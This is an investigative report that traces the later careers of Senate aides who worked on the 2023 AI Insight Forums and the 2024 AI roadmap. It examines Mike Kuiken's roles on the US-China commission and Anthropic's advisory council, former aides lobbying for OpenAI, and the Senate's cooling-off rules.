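# Where the Senate staff behind the 2023 AI Insight Forums and the 2024 AI roadmap went next

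## The forums, the roadmap and the staff who worked on them

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed sessions on artificial intelligence that four US senators hosted for their colleagues and invited guests in autumn 2023. The hosts were Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader; Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico; and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, and in May 2024 they published a "roadmap", a long list of AI policy topics for Senate committees to take up.

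Aides did much of the work that the senators signed. Where those aides went next is a question about the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industries it oversees. An aide who helped run the forums knows which senators care about which parts of AI policy, and that knowledge is obviously useful to AI companies and lobbying firms. Identifying the aides is harder than it sounds. Press coverage from the summer before the forums names five, from three of the four offices.

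### What the Working Group did

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023. He argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running log for Tech Policy Press. Senators first attended three briefings over the summer, the last of which was the first classified all-senator briefing solely on AI. The nine forums then took place over six days between 13 September and 6 December, with two on each of three dates. After a general opening session, they covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security.

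More than 150 outside experts took part in the forums. The first session included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the heads of the Writers Guild and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The senators moderated. Schumer said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the session would have two one-hour halves and that he and Young would lead the first. The group also invited Senate staff to listen, and Miller describes the room at the eighth forum as unusually crowded with guests and congressional staffers. The four senators had met every couple of weeks since June to prepare for the forums, according to *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*, from Senator Heinrich's office.

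The roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 15 May 2024 and is 31 pages long (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). It is not a bill. The senators sent the issues to the committees with jurisdiction over them instead of proposing a comprehensive AI law like Europe's (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024, *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*).

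In the roadmap, the senators mostly "encourage" committees to "consider" or "explore" things, and only occasionally commit themselves further. They call for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, a level that an earlier national commission had recommended. They support a strong federal privacy law but don't draft one. They also ask committees to work out when the government should require the most capable AI systems to be evaluated before release. An appendix lists the participants in every forum and summarises the discussions.

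Schumer had already told the guests, in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, that the Senate would rely on its committees to lead after the forums. "The staff behind the roadmap" therefore means the people who organised the meetings and wrote a policy agenda. They did not write an AI statute, and other aides, working for the committees, were to draft any bills that followed.

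The senators credit no aide in the roadmap. They thank the experts, and mention Senate staff only as people whom the group invited to attend. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) thanked the Rules Committee for the use of its room, the Capitol Police, and the crews who set up the dais and handled the sound, but no policy aide. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he thanked "all the staff" for the many hours they had put in and called his own staff instrumental, but named no one.

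### Who the staff were

Most of the names come from two short lists by the news outlet Axios. In June 2023 it profiled the Democratic aides working on AI legislation in Congress, and in July it profiled the Republican aides. Five people on the lists were salaried aides to members of the Working Group.

| Aide | Senator and job in mid-2023 | Earlier career | What Axios expected |
|---|---|---|---|
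| Mike Kuiken | Schumer, national security adviser | More than 12 years with the Senate Armed Services Committee | "Instrumental" in getting an AI law passed |
| Jon Cardinal | Schumer, economic policy director | More than a decade with Senator Kirsten Gillibrand | "Instrumental", alongside Kuiken |
| Lauren O'Brien | Young, legislative director | Senior policy adviser at the law and lobbying firm Akin Gump | Leading Young's AI efforts with Cheever |
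| Dan Cheever | Young, legislative assistant | With Young since Young's time in the House | Leading Young's AI efforts with O'Brien |
| Dan Adelstein | Rounds, national security adviser | Adviser to Senator Pat Toomey | No specific role |

Axios published both lists before the first forum and about ten months before the roadmap, so they are a reporter's account of who was going to lead. They are decent evidence, since congressional offices do not usually reassign a legislative director's main project over a summer, but they are weaker than a record of who drafted the text and would miss anyone who joined later. The evidence is also stronger for some people than for others. Axios wrote that O'Brien and Cheever "will be leading" Young's work. For Adelstein, it noted only that Rounds belonged to Schumer's AI group, and then described a long career in national security. There is little reason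 to count Adelstein among the core staff beyond his inclusion in a list of aides working on AI bills.

Kuiken is the only person for whom there is better evidence than a forecast. UC San Diego's *Mike Kuiken*, a biography of him as a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, credits him with a key role in "establishing and managing" the forums. The Hoover Institution's *Mike Kuiken* credits him with helping to establish them but doesn't mention managing them. People often supply the text of such biographies themselves, so neither is independent evidence. Schumer's remarks on the Senate floor are more useful. The Congressional Record (2024) for 2 May carries his tribute to Kuiken, and Axios' *Schumer loses longtime national security adviser* (2024) quotes floor remarks from the same month in which he said that without Kuiken "we would be nowhere in preparing for the future of AI" in national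 security. That praise covers only national security, not the whole roadmap, and Kuiken's last week in the Senate was the week before the roadmap came out.

Cardinal's role is less clear, and sources differ on his title. Axios called him economic policy director, while biographies from SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, give "Director of Economic Development". ITIF's *Jon Cardinal* adds that he managed Schumer's relationships with chief executives and the wider private sector. He may have drawn up the forums' guest list, since many chief executives attended the first one, but that is a guess because neither biography mentions the forums.

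A third Schumer aide, Didier Barjon, was the senator's legislative assistant for technology and telecommunications in 2024, according to The Hill's *Didier Barjon* (2024). With that portfolio, he may well have worked on the roadmap, but the profile covers his career and his work for a network of Black men on Capitol Hill and does not mention AI. His portfolio alone is not evidence that he worked on the roadmap, so he is not counted among the core staff unless a source connects him to it.

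Axios named nobody from Heinrich's office, but somebody there was almost certainly working on AI with the group, so a list of five core staff is probably at least one name short. His office said he had a lead role in the group, and at the sixth forum Schumer told the other three senators that "you and your staffs have been incredible partners" in organising the series. The roadmap also endorses the CREATE AI Act, a bill Heinrich introduced in July 2023 to give researchers shared computing power and data.

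Fourteen of the twenty people named in the Axios lists worked outside the four senators' offices. Michelle Benecke, for instance, was senior counsel to the Senate's homeland security committee, and Rafi Martina advised Mark Warner, the chair of the Intelligence Committee. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) predicted that any substantive work would happen at committee level, among aides like these. They may have had more influence on AI bills than anyone in the table, but they are not included in it because, as far as the lists show, they were not running the forums.

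### Core staff, fellows and earlier alumni

Coverage of Congress and AI tends to group together people with very different connections to the forums. In this report, "core staff" means aides on a senator's payroll whom a published source names as working on the group's AI effort. These are currently the five people in the table.

Fellows are specialists who work in a congressional office for a limited time while an outside organisation pays them. Young's office had one in 2023, the mathematician Duncan Wright, whose fellowship came from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A fellow's departure is less significant than a staffer's because the placement was always temporary. Earlier alumni left one of the four offices before the forums began. They may know the senators well, but they did not work on the forums or the roadmap as Senate aides.

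Reggie Babin, Schumer's former chief counsel, left Schumer's office before the first forum. He went on a podcast to explain the roadmap the day it was released, and the episode description for POLITICO Tech's *Chuck Schumer just fired the Senate’s AI starting gun* says he worked for Schumer until 2022. Akin's *Reggie Babin Discusses AI Roadmap with POLITICO Tech and Washington Post* (2024) introduces him as a lobbyist at the firm and Schumer's former chief counsel but omits that date, so a reader could reasonably conclude that he had helped design the roadmap before leaving to lobby.

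O'Brien had also worked for Akin before she joined Young. A tally of roadmap staff with ties to Akin would therefore come to two, but one left the Senate too early to count, and O'Brien moved from the firm to the Senate.

### How a move gets into the record

The Secretary of the Senate, the chamber's chief administrative officer, publishes a spending report every six months that lists each office's employees with their job titles and pay. It is the closest thing to an official record of Senate employment. Successive reports show roughly when an aide arrived, was promoted or left. They could resolve small discrepancies such as Kuiken's length of service, which Axios put at more than six years in June 2023 and more than five in May 2024.

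However, payroll reports don't show what staff did after they left. A name that disappears from one office's payroll may reappear on a committee's, and a majority leader has both a leadership office and a personal one, so searching a single payroll can wrongly suggest that someone left. Job titles rarely show who worked on AI, and fellows with outside funding may not be listed at all.

LegiStorm, a commercial database, compiles these records into career histories for individual aides. Its entries for their Senate years are about as reliable as the underlying reports. It has to draw on other sources for later jobs, so an entry with no new employer may only mean that LegiStorm has not found one.

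Press columns on job changes are quicker and much patchier. Axios (2024) ran a monthly feature on moves in technology policy and asked readers to send in tips. That favours senior people and those whose new employers want the publicity. A legislative assistant who changes jobs quietly could easily be missed. Even a prominent entry can omit the new employer, as in June 2024, when the column reported that Kuiken had left for the private sector.

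Employers' biographies fill some of those gaps, because they name the new post and often describe the old one. But many are undated, so they don't show when someone started a job or whether they held another in between. They can also be out of date. ITIF's page still describes Cardinal as "currently" working for Schumer, but the first entry in its list of recent events is from June 2021, so the page isn't evidence of where he works today.

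Lobbying disclosures are the most formal source on where former Senate aides went next. These public filings list a client, its lobbyists, the issues and the money, and a field called "covered official position" shows each lobbyist's recent government jobs. A match there is strong evidence that a former aide is lobbying for a particular client. But a missing name proves little, because the law requires registration only from people whose lobbying passes certain thresholds. A former aide who advises a company on strategy, or manages others who lobby, may never need to file. Some former aides are also barred from lobbying certain former colleagues during a cooling-off period, so their names can be missing from the filings for a year or more after they start work in the industry.

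## What announcements and biographies show about the core staff

Of the five core staff, only Mike Kuiken has a public record of later jobs. He now sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and is vice chair of a commission that advises Congress on China. No published move turned up for the other four, nor for Didier Barjon or whoever handled AI in Heinrich's office.

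### Kuiken's jobs since May 2024

Kuiken left the Senate after nearly 23 years, in the week before the senators released the roadmap. A Schumer spokesperson told Axios that he was heading to the private sector but did not name an employer. There may not have been one, since he later appears as the head of his own firm.

"Private sector" described only part of what Kuiken did next. One of his first roles after leaving Schumer's office was on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), to which Schumer had already appointed him for a term ending on 31 December 2025. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for American national security. The commission sends Congress a report with recommendations every year, so Kuiken continued to advise Congress. Under the statute reproduced in USCC's *Charter*, the party leaders in the House and Senate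 choose three members each, twelve in all, though the Senate's president pro tempore formally appoints the Senate leaders' choices.

Schumer later gave Kuiken a second term on the U.S.-China Commission, which runs to the end of 2027. USCC's *Taylor Budowich Appointed to U.S.-China Commission* (2026), a press release of 5 January, announced the reappointment and said the commissioners had picked Kuiken as vice chair for 2026.

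His private roles are harder to date because his official biography, USCC's *Michael Kuiken*, gives no start dates for them. It lists him as the managing member of Silver Valley Strategies, where he advises founders, chief executives and investors on "geopolitical and government strategies". He is also a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and an adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works on technology competition with China. He has two board seats, one at the National Defense Industrial Association, a defence trade group. The Hoover Institution's biography of him is almost word for word the same, so the two amount to one source.

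Kuiken was at Hoover and SCSP by August 2025, when Anthropic listed both affiliations. Anthropic did not list Silver Valley, and the earliest biography to name it dates from 2026, when he was vice chair. He was probably advising companies well before then. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's speaker biography, *Michael Kuiken*, still calls him an ordinary commissioner but already describes him as an adviser to the leaders of investment, AI, defence and technology firms. UC San Diego describes him as a consultant to multinational companies as well. None of these biographies names a client.

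### Anthropic's advisory council

Anthropic named Kuiken one of eleven founding members of its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025, about fifteen months after he left the Senate (Anthropic, 2025). The others included a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting defence secretary, two former heads of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, and former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester.

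Anthropic wants the council to help it find and develop uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. It also wants members to strengthen its partnerships with government and support industry standards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way for the company to secure its place in a well-funded national security market. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that wants government partnerships usually wants government customers too.

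Kuiken's Senate career was part of his appeal to Anthropic, which singled out former national security advisers to congressional leaders of both parties when it described the council's membership. The two members who fit that description were Kuiken and Josh Hodges, a former adviser to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Hodges, like Kuiken, was a member of the China commission, according to the member list in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. Anthropic's advisers therefore held two of the commission's twelve seats in August 2025.

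The announcement doesn't say whether council members are paid. Some companies pay advisers in cash or shares and others pay nothing, so the seat alone isn't evidence that Kuiken has a financial interest in Anthropic.

Membership doesn't make Kuiken an employee, either. Anthropic introduced several members by the jobs they held elsewhere. Patrick Shanahan, for instance, was running the aircraft parts maker Spirit AeroSystems at the time. Advising a company on how governments might use its products is also different from lobbying, which means contacting officials on a client's behalf. The two can overlap when the adviser's tasks include "public-private partnerships", since introductions to the right officials are among the more useful things a former Senate aide can offer. But the announcement doesn't assign Kuiken that kind of work. The evidence supports saying that a Schumer aide who helped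 run the AI forums now advises Anthropic, but not that he "went to work for Anthropic" or "lobbies for Anthropic".

### What he has said about the forums, AI and China

Kuiken talked about organising the forums in *A Conversation with Mike Kuiken*, an episode of the podcast Memos to the President. The episode summary advertises "behind-the-scenes insights" into how the forums came together, which fits the accounts of him as an organiser and not just an early supporter of the idea. However, the podcast is a friendly source, since the interviewer, Ylli Bajraktari, runs SCSP, which Kuiken advises.

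He has said more in public about China. In late 2025 he and another commissioner, Leland Miller, discussed the commission's work in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Kuiken recalled that the top recommendation in the previous year's report had been "a Manhattan-style project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work). He said he had worked on the recommendation with Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, and added, "We were way ahead of the curve." The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that private investors had done it without the government.

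That recommendation was much bolder than the roadmap. The senators had asked for a large increase in research money and left the details to committees. Later the same year, the commission invoked the Manhattan Project. Kuiken had helped with both, so the difference may have more to do with the two bodies than with him. Four senators from two parties needed a text they could all sign. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that congressional staff have to deal with the "alligators closest to the boat", while the commission's job is to look further ahead.

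The two commissioners also discussed export controls, the rules on which technologies American companies may sell abroad. Several departments share responsibility for these controls and for sanctions, and Kuiken complained that decisions stall with mid-level officials. He and Miller had worked on a recommendation to put these powers in a single body with much closer links to the intelligence agencies. He also wanted more money for basic science and for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls.

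By 2026 Kuiken was putting more emphasis on data. The commission argued in an August report that China treats data as a strategic national asset and that this could give it an advantage in AI. On this account, American AI companies have nearly exhausted the open internet as training material, while China is collecting factory and business data that web crawlers can't reach. Kuiken said the commission's most important recommendation was for Congress to write a national data strategy and study how the government could treat data as an economic asset. These details come from 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that relays a Reuters report. Its tone is openly hostile to the commission and Kuiken's words have been translated, so it is more reliable for the gist of what he said than for his exact wording.

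He and the commission's chair, Randall Schriver, had just led a delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July 2026, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). According to the Guancha article, he complained afterwards of a cool reception and of many meetings that did not take place. The article also quotes Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder.

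AI remained one of the commission's top concerns in its annual report that November. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reported 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, and identified AI, chips and data security as the main themes.

### Is there a conflict of interest?

Kuiken helps write recommendations to Congress about AI while advising a company that sells it. Some of those recommendations could affect Anthropic. Stricter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a national data strategy might open up government data to companies short of training material. He may well support both on their merits, and there is no sign that Anthropic asked him to. The AGI recommendation can't have come from his seat on the council, because the commission made it in 2024 and the council didn't exist until August 2025.

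Commissioners also have access to classified information. The charter requires every member to hold a security clearance and lets the commission request information from the Defense Department and the CIA. Part of the commission's annual report is classified. When Schneider asked about a 2025 recommendation on advanced technology competition with China, Kuiken referred him only to the classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether the recommendation concerns AI companies.

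The charter has no clause on outside work or on when members should step aside from a decision. It covers members' appointment, pay, travel and clearances, and USCC's *Fact Sheet* notes that House rules apply to travel by members and staff. A rule on outside work could exist elsewhere, since the charter sets members' pay by reference to an older statute, and the commission may have an internal ethics policy. Commissioners do hold outside jobs. Miller is chief executive of China Beige Book, and Hodges worked for the telecoms company VEON while a commissioner. Congress wanted members with expertise in national security and US-China relations, and many people with that expertise make their living from it.

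Kuiken's influence also has limits. He has one of twelve votes, and Congress can ignore the commission's recommendations. Miller, who is also a commissioner, told ChinaTalk that staff regularly push back when commissioners want to say something the evidence doesn't support. He is vouching for his own commission, but his claim about how the reports get written is specific.

Neither Kuiken, the commission nor Anthropic appears to have addressed the conflict-of-interest question in public, and it isn't clear that anyone has asked them about it. But the commission mentions the Anthropic council in its biography of Kuiken, and Anthropic mentioned the commission in its announcement. When ChinaTalk introduced him in an interview that covered AGI, it listed his Hoover, Senate and commission posts but not his Anthropic one.

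The Anthropic seat is probably less of a concern than Silver Valley's clients, because anyone can look up the seat. Kuiken has described himself as an adviser to AI firms in general, and without a list of them, outsiders can't tell which of the commission's recommendations might affect a company that pays him. A published client list, or a public rule on when commissioners must step aside, would resolve most of the problem. There is an obvious overlap of interests, but no evidence that he has misused it.

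### The other aides

The last dated record of Jon Cardinal's Senate work is from June 2023, when Axios identified him as Schumer's economic policy director. No published record of a later move was found. His contacts with chief executives would make him an attractive hire for an AI or semiconductor company, which is a reason to check for a move but not evidence that he made one.

Both of Young's aides were still in his office in July 2023, Lauren O'Brien as legislative director and Dan Cheever as a legislative assistant. No published move was found for either. Because O'Brien's name is so common, a Lauren O'Brien on a company's policy team would count only if her biography also mentioned Young's office or her earlier job at Akin. Cheever may have been promoted since 2023 and still work in the Senate under a different title.

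Dan Adelstein was Rounds's national security adviser at the same date, and again no published source shows a move. He had the weakest claim to be counted among the core staff, so a later job in AI would be weaker evidence about the forums than the same job would be for O'Brien or Cheever.

Barjon was still Schumer's legislative assistant for technology and telecommunications when The Hill profiled him in 2024. His is the most recent confirmed Senate post of anyone here apart from Kuiken, but no source has yet connected him to the roadmap or reported a later job. No name has been found for the aide who worked on AI in Heinrich's office, so that person's next job can't be traced.

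The last firm date for Cardinal and the three Republican aides is now more than three years old, so any of them could have left long ago or could still be in the same office. Kuiken's moves are visible largely because he went to a public commission that issues press releases and a company that wanted people to know who was advising it. One of the five aides is known to have gone on to advise an AI company, but the outcome for the other four is unknown, so these results shouldn't be read as a rate of one in five.

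| Person | Senate role | Later role | Date | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Kuiken | Schumer, national security adviser until May 2024 | Member, U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Appointed by May 2024; term now runs to end of 2027 | News report, official biography |
| | | Vice chair of the commission | Announced January 2026 | Official press release |
| | | Member, Anthropic advisory council | August 2025 | Company announcement |
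| | | Hoover Institution fellow; SCSP adviser | By August 2025 | Company announcement, biographies |
| | | Head of Silver Valley Strategies | By 2026 | Official biography |
| Jon Cardinal | Schumer, economic policy director | No published move found | Last confirmed June 2023 | News report |
| Lauren O'Brien | Young, legislative director | No published move found | Last confirmed July 2023 | News report |
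| Dan Cheever | Young, legislative assistant | No published move found | Last confirmed July 2023 | News report |
| Dan Adelstein | Rounds, national security adviser | No published move found | Last confirmed July 2023 | News report |
| Didier Barjon (not core staff) | Schumer, legislative assistant | No published move found | Last confirmed 2024 | News profile |
| Heinrich's AI aide | Name unknown | Cannot be traced | None | None |

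## What lobbying disclosures show about former aides and AI companies

Two former aides to senators in the AI Working Group began lobbying for OpenAI during the forums. Reggie Babin, once Schumer's chief counsel, works at the law firm Akin, and Tony Samp, a former adviser to Heinrich, leads the AI policy practice at another firm, DLA Piper. Both had left the Senate before the forums began, so they count as earlier alumni. None of the core staff has appeared in a lobbying filing so far.

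### How a disclosure works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a lobbying firm to register each client separately and report on each one every quarter. A company with its own lobbyists files for itself. The registration names everyone the firm expects to lobby for the client. The quarterly report names the people who did so, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the lobbying income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

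Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) for OpenAI has a "covered official position" field for any covered government post that a lobbyist held in the twenty years before first lobbying for that client. Babin's entry lists his job titles and years in Schumer's office.

Other entries are less helpful. DLA Piper lists three congressional jobs for Samp but no dates. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025, on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), lists no past government jobs for any of its four in-house lobbyists. *OpenAI registers to lobby* (Oprysko, 2023), an edition of POLITICO's lobbying newsletter, reports that one of them, Chan Park, spent eight years on Capitol Hill and worked as an attorney for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Park's Senate job may be on an earlier filing, but anyone who searched only this report for former Senate staff would miss him.

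The issues field can be specific. In early 2026 Anthropic listed Defense Department procurement and "acceptable use policy", which Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) identified as the central issue in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. But companies don't have to disclose what they asked for or which senators they met, and the entry for contacts lists only "U.S. Senate".

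Under the Act, someone is a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Advisers and in-house policy managers can stay below these thresholds. DLA Piper helped Sam Altman prepare for a Senate hearing in spring 2023, as Oprysko notes, but the firm reported that its lobbying for OpenAI began in October. The federal forms also omit lobbying of state governments, where much of the fight over AI rules now takes place.

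### How long former aides have to wait

Everyone who leaves the Senate faces some cooling-off period. The strictest one for staff applies to those who earned at least 75% of a senator's salary for 60 days or more in their final year, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest*. That threshold was $130,500 in 2020, and the committee's *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026) still uses the same figure to determine which staff must report job negotiations.

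Both a criminal statute (18 U.S.C. 207) and Senate Rule 37 bar these senior staff from lobbying anyone in the Senate for a year after they leave. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Employment Negotiations and Recusal Quick Reference* (2020) sets out a narrower rule for other staff. Senators have to wait two years.

| Former job | Whom the person may not lobby for one year |
|---|---|
| Senior staff, on $130,500 or more | Any senator or Senate employee |
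| Lower-paid staff in a senator's personal office | That office, plus any committee for which they did substantive work |
| Lower-paid committee staff | Members and staff of that committee |
| Lower-paid leadership staff | Their party's leaders and those leaders' staff, including their former senator's personal staff |

The ordinary one-year ban covers only contact with people in the Senate, so a senior aide could join an AI company the day after leaving and advise its lobbyists on whom to call. It doesn't stop a former Senate aide from lobbying the House. For work on behalf of foreign governments, the statute also forbids former senior staff to "aid or advise" the client. Any one-year ban on Mike Kuiken had expired by the time he joined Anthropic's advisory council.

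Senior staff must file a form with the Ethics Committee within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job, but these forms are not public. The Secretary of the Senate publishes a list of former senior staff who are subject to the ban. The list could show when any core aides who earned enough to be on it left, but not who their new employers are.

### Reggie Babin at Akin

Babin was counsel to Schumer from 2017 and chief counsel from 2020 to 2022. Akin began working for OpenAI on 21 November 2023, according to its registration, about two weeks before the last two forums. Babin's colleagues on the account included Ed Pagano, the Obama White House's former liaison to the Senate, and Casey Higgins, a former aide to Republican Speaker Paul Ryan.

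Akin signed the form on 22 December, after the forums had ended, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* (2023) reported it four days later. During the final sessions, the public could not have learned from the filings that a former Schumer aide was lobbying for OpenAI, whose chief executive had attended the first session.

Babin's registration gives only years, so it doesn't show whether his cooling-off period had ended. A one-year ban would still have applied only if he had left Schumer's office in the last six weeks of 2022, and even then he could legally have lobbied the House. There is no evidence that he broke the rules.

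When the roadmap came out the following May, Babin praised it in the Washington Post. He said the aim had been to satisfy the 80% of stakeholders in the middle, and added, "I think the working group hit that mark." Akin publicised the comment without mentioning that one of those stakeholders, OpenAI, was a client.

Akin was still lobbying for OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, reports that OpenAI paid the firm $80,000 that quarter for work on AI legislation, data centres and the workforce. This total is for the whole firm, so it doesn't show whether Babin was still on the account. He was still working on AI in November 2026, when Jacobin's *Chuck Schumer’s Former Aides Now Lobby for Corporate America* (2026) described Schumer's former chief counsel as the leader of a top lobbying firm's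 AI practice.

### Tony Samp at DLA Piper

DLA Piper began lobbying for OpenAI on 2 October 2023, less than three weeks after the first forum. Samp and a colleague, Steven Phillips, were OpenAI's first outside federal lobbyists. Park, OpenAI's first in-house lobbyist, started the next day.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes Samp as the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in the technology. Oprysko calls him the founding director of the Senate's "AI Working Group", the separate and newer group that ran the forums, but this is almost certainly a slip. If Oprysko were right, Samp would have helped to set up the group behind the forums, and his move to lobbying for OpenAI would be the clearest case of the revolving door in this story.

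Samp's link to the roadmap is less direct. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a summary of DLA Piper's filings, lists the CREATE AI Act among the bills the firm mentioned. Heinrich, Samp's old boss, sponsored that bill, and the roadmap endorsed it. So Samp was on a team that lobbied on one of the few specific bills the four senators backed. The filings don't show what the team asked for or whether Samp spoke to Heinrich's office. OpenAI may simply have supported a bill that would give researchers more computing power, and Heinrich had introduced it before the firm registered.

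OpenAI paid DLA Piper $50,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. Bloomberg Government found that the firm's other clients in the field include Lazarus AI, the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the Association for Advancing Automation. DLA Piper (2025) also registered Samp as a lobbyist for NODA AI, a defence company that works on autonomous systems, from 27 October 2025. He was to lobby on federal funding and policy for AI in national security.

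### Do the core staff appear?

The OpenAI and Anthropic filings described here list 17 lobbyists: six at Akin and DLA Piper, four at OpenAI and seven at Anthropic. They do not list Kuiken, Jon Cardinal, Lauren O'Brien, Dan Cheever, Dan Adelstein or Didier Barjon, who handled technology for Schumer.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter covers a period when Kuiken was already on the company's advisory council. It lists seven lobbyists, including a former legislative director to Senator Patty Murray, but none with a disclosed job for any of the four Working Group senators. This supports the view that Kuiken advises Anthropic without lobbying for it, at least in that quarter.

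These filings are weak evidence about the other aides. They cover two AI companies at a few points in time, and OpenAI alone had two more outside firms in early 2026. A former aide could also be lobbying for a chip maker, a bank or a university. Searching the whole database for each aide's name would be much more informative.

### Why a thousand filings are not a thousand people

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, searched the lobbying database in November 2026 and found "upwards of a thousand reports" since the start of 2025 that named former Schumer staffers. Schumer was then running to lead the incoming Democratic majority in the Senate. The number of reports naming former staffers of his rival, Chris Van Hollen, was a fraction of that.

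The count is of reports, and one lobbyist can appear in many of them. There were eight rounds of quarterly filings between January 2025 and November 2026. Someone with fifteen clients throughout would appear in 120 reports, so nine such people would account for more than a thousand. The number of former aides is probably higher than nine, because many lobbyists have fewer clients, but it could easily be only in the dozens.

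A search for Schumer's name also returns people who barely worked for him. In a report by the American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, one lobbyist's only listed job with Schumer is "Intern". The form covers the previous twenty years, so the results can also include people who left his office long before ChatGPT existed.

Most of the examples in the article don't involve AI companies. Matt Fuentes, for instance, advised Schumer on health policy for eight years and now lobbies for the American Medical Association, drugmakers and insurers. He has lobbied on AI, but for two insurers, about its use in deciding which treatments to approve in advance. Even a search for "Schumer" and "artificial intelligence" would therefore find people with no connection to the AI industry or the forums.

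The comparison with Van Hollen is also less striking because Schumer has led the Senate Democrats since 2017 and has had two offices to staff. He would have more former aides even if he did nothing to help them find jobs.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *Generative Influence* that counting only lobbyists understates the scale of AI lobbying, since several companies often hire the same person. It therefore counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. That is a sensible way to measure how much lobbying goes on, but tracking where aides went requires a count of individual people, which Jacobin's figure doesn't provide.

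### Does the alumni network matter?

Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, thinks the network is valuable in itself. He told Jacobin that aides who go into the private sector "stay tethered to their former boss". He said former Schumer aides mentor the current ones, sometimes on harmless matters such as how to handle the senator, and that these relationships make the alumni "super valuable" to companies looking to hire.

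If Hauser is right, it matters less that Babin left before the forums, because he could know the organisers without having been one. A list limited to core staff would then leave out some of the people with the most useful contacts.

Lobbyists reply that clients are paying for knowledge. Samp told Bloomberg Government that he was getting briefings on AI "before it was cool". A company that has never dealt with Congress does need someone to explain how a bill moves. Tech companies aren't the only ones who hire such people. Paul Stimers, a partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, said he was at Schumer and Young's discussion of AI policy, as were Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. He was there for the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the tech industry. A ban on hiring former insiders might hurt groups like that more than it would hurt OpenAI, which can afford a large policy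 team.

The work is also legal once the cooling-off period is over. That is a good answer to any accusation that Babin or Samp broke the rules, but it doesn't address Hauser's complaint, which is about influence the rules allow.

Lobbying firms sell both expertise and contacts, and the two are hard to separate. Babin's entry in a directory of lawyers, Legal 500's *Reggie Babin*, advertises both his expertise in federal policy and his "deep relationships across Congress." In one quarter in early 2026, with Republicans in control of the White House and the Senate, OpenAI paid more to Miller Strategies than to Akin and DLA Piper combined ($150,000 against $130,000). Jeff Miller, who runs Miller Strategies, is a major Republican fundraiser. This spending hints that contacts matter, since an election changes the value of knowing a particular party's leaders but not a lobbyist's expertise in AI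 policy. However, the figures cover only one quarter, and there could be other reasons for the difference.

### Jessica Schumer and Josh Vlasto

*OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Schumer's daughter Jessica in September 2026 to oversee policy and partnerships across the Northeast. She had been chief of staff of the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and then led Amazon's public policy work in New York. No source shows that she worked on her father's Senate staff or was connected to the forums, so she doesn't count as a forum aide who joined an AI company.

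In *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer's Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us*, written for Hauser's group, Yauch-Lewis (2026) cites Schumer's daughter as an example of powerful families' ties to big companies. Those ties are a fair subject for criticism, but they are a separate issue from the revolving door. "Lobbyist" is also a loose description, since OpenAI announced her as one of three hires for state policy, which federal filings wouldn't cover. Senate rules also restrict lobbying contact between a senator's office and a family member whose employer has registered lobbyists, as OpenAI does.

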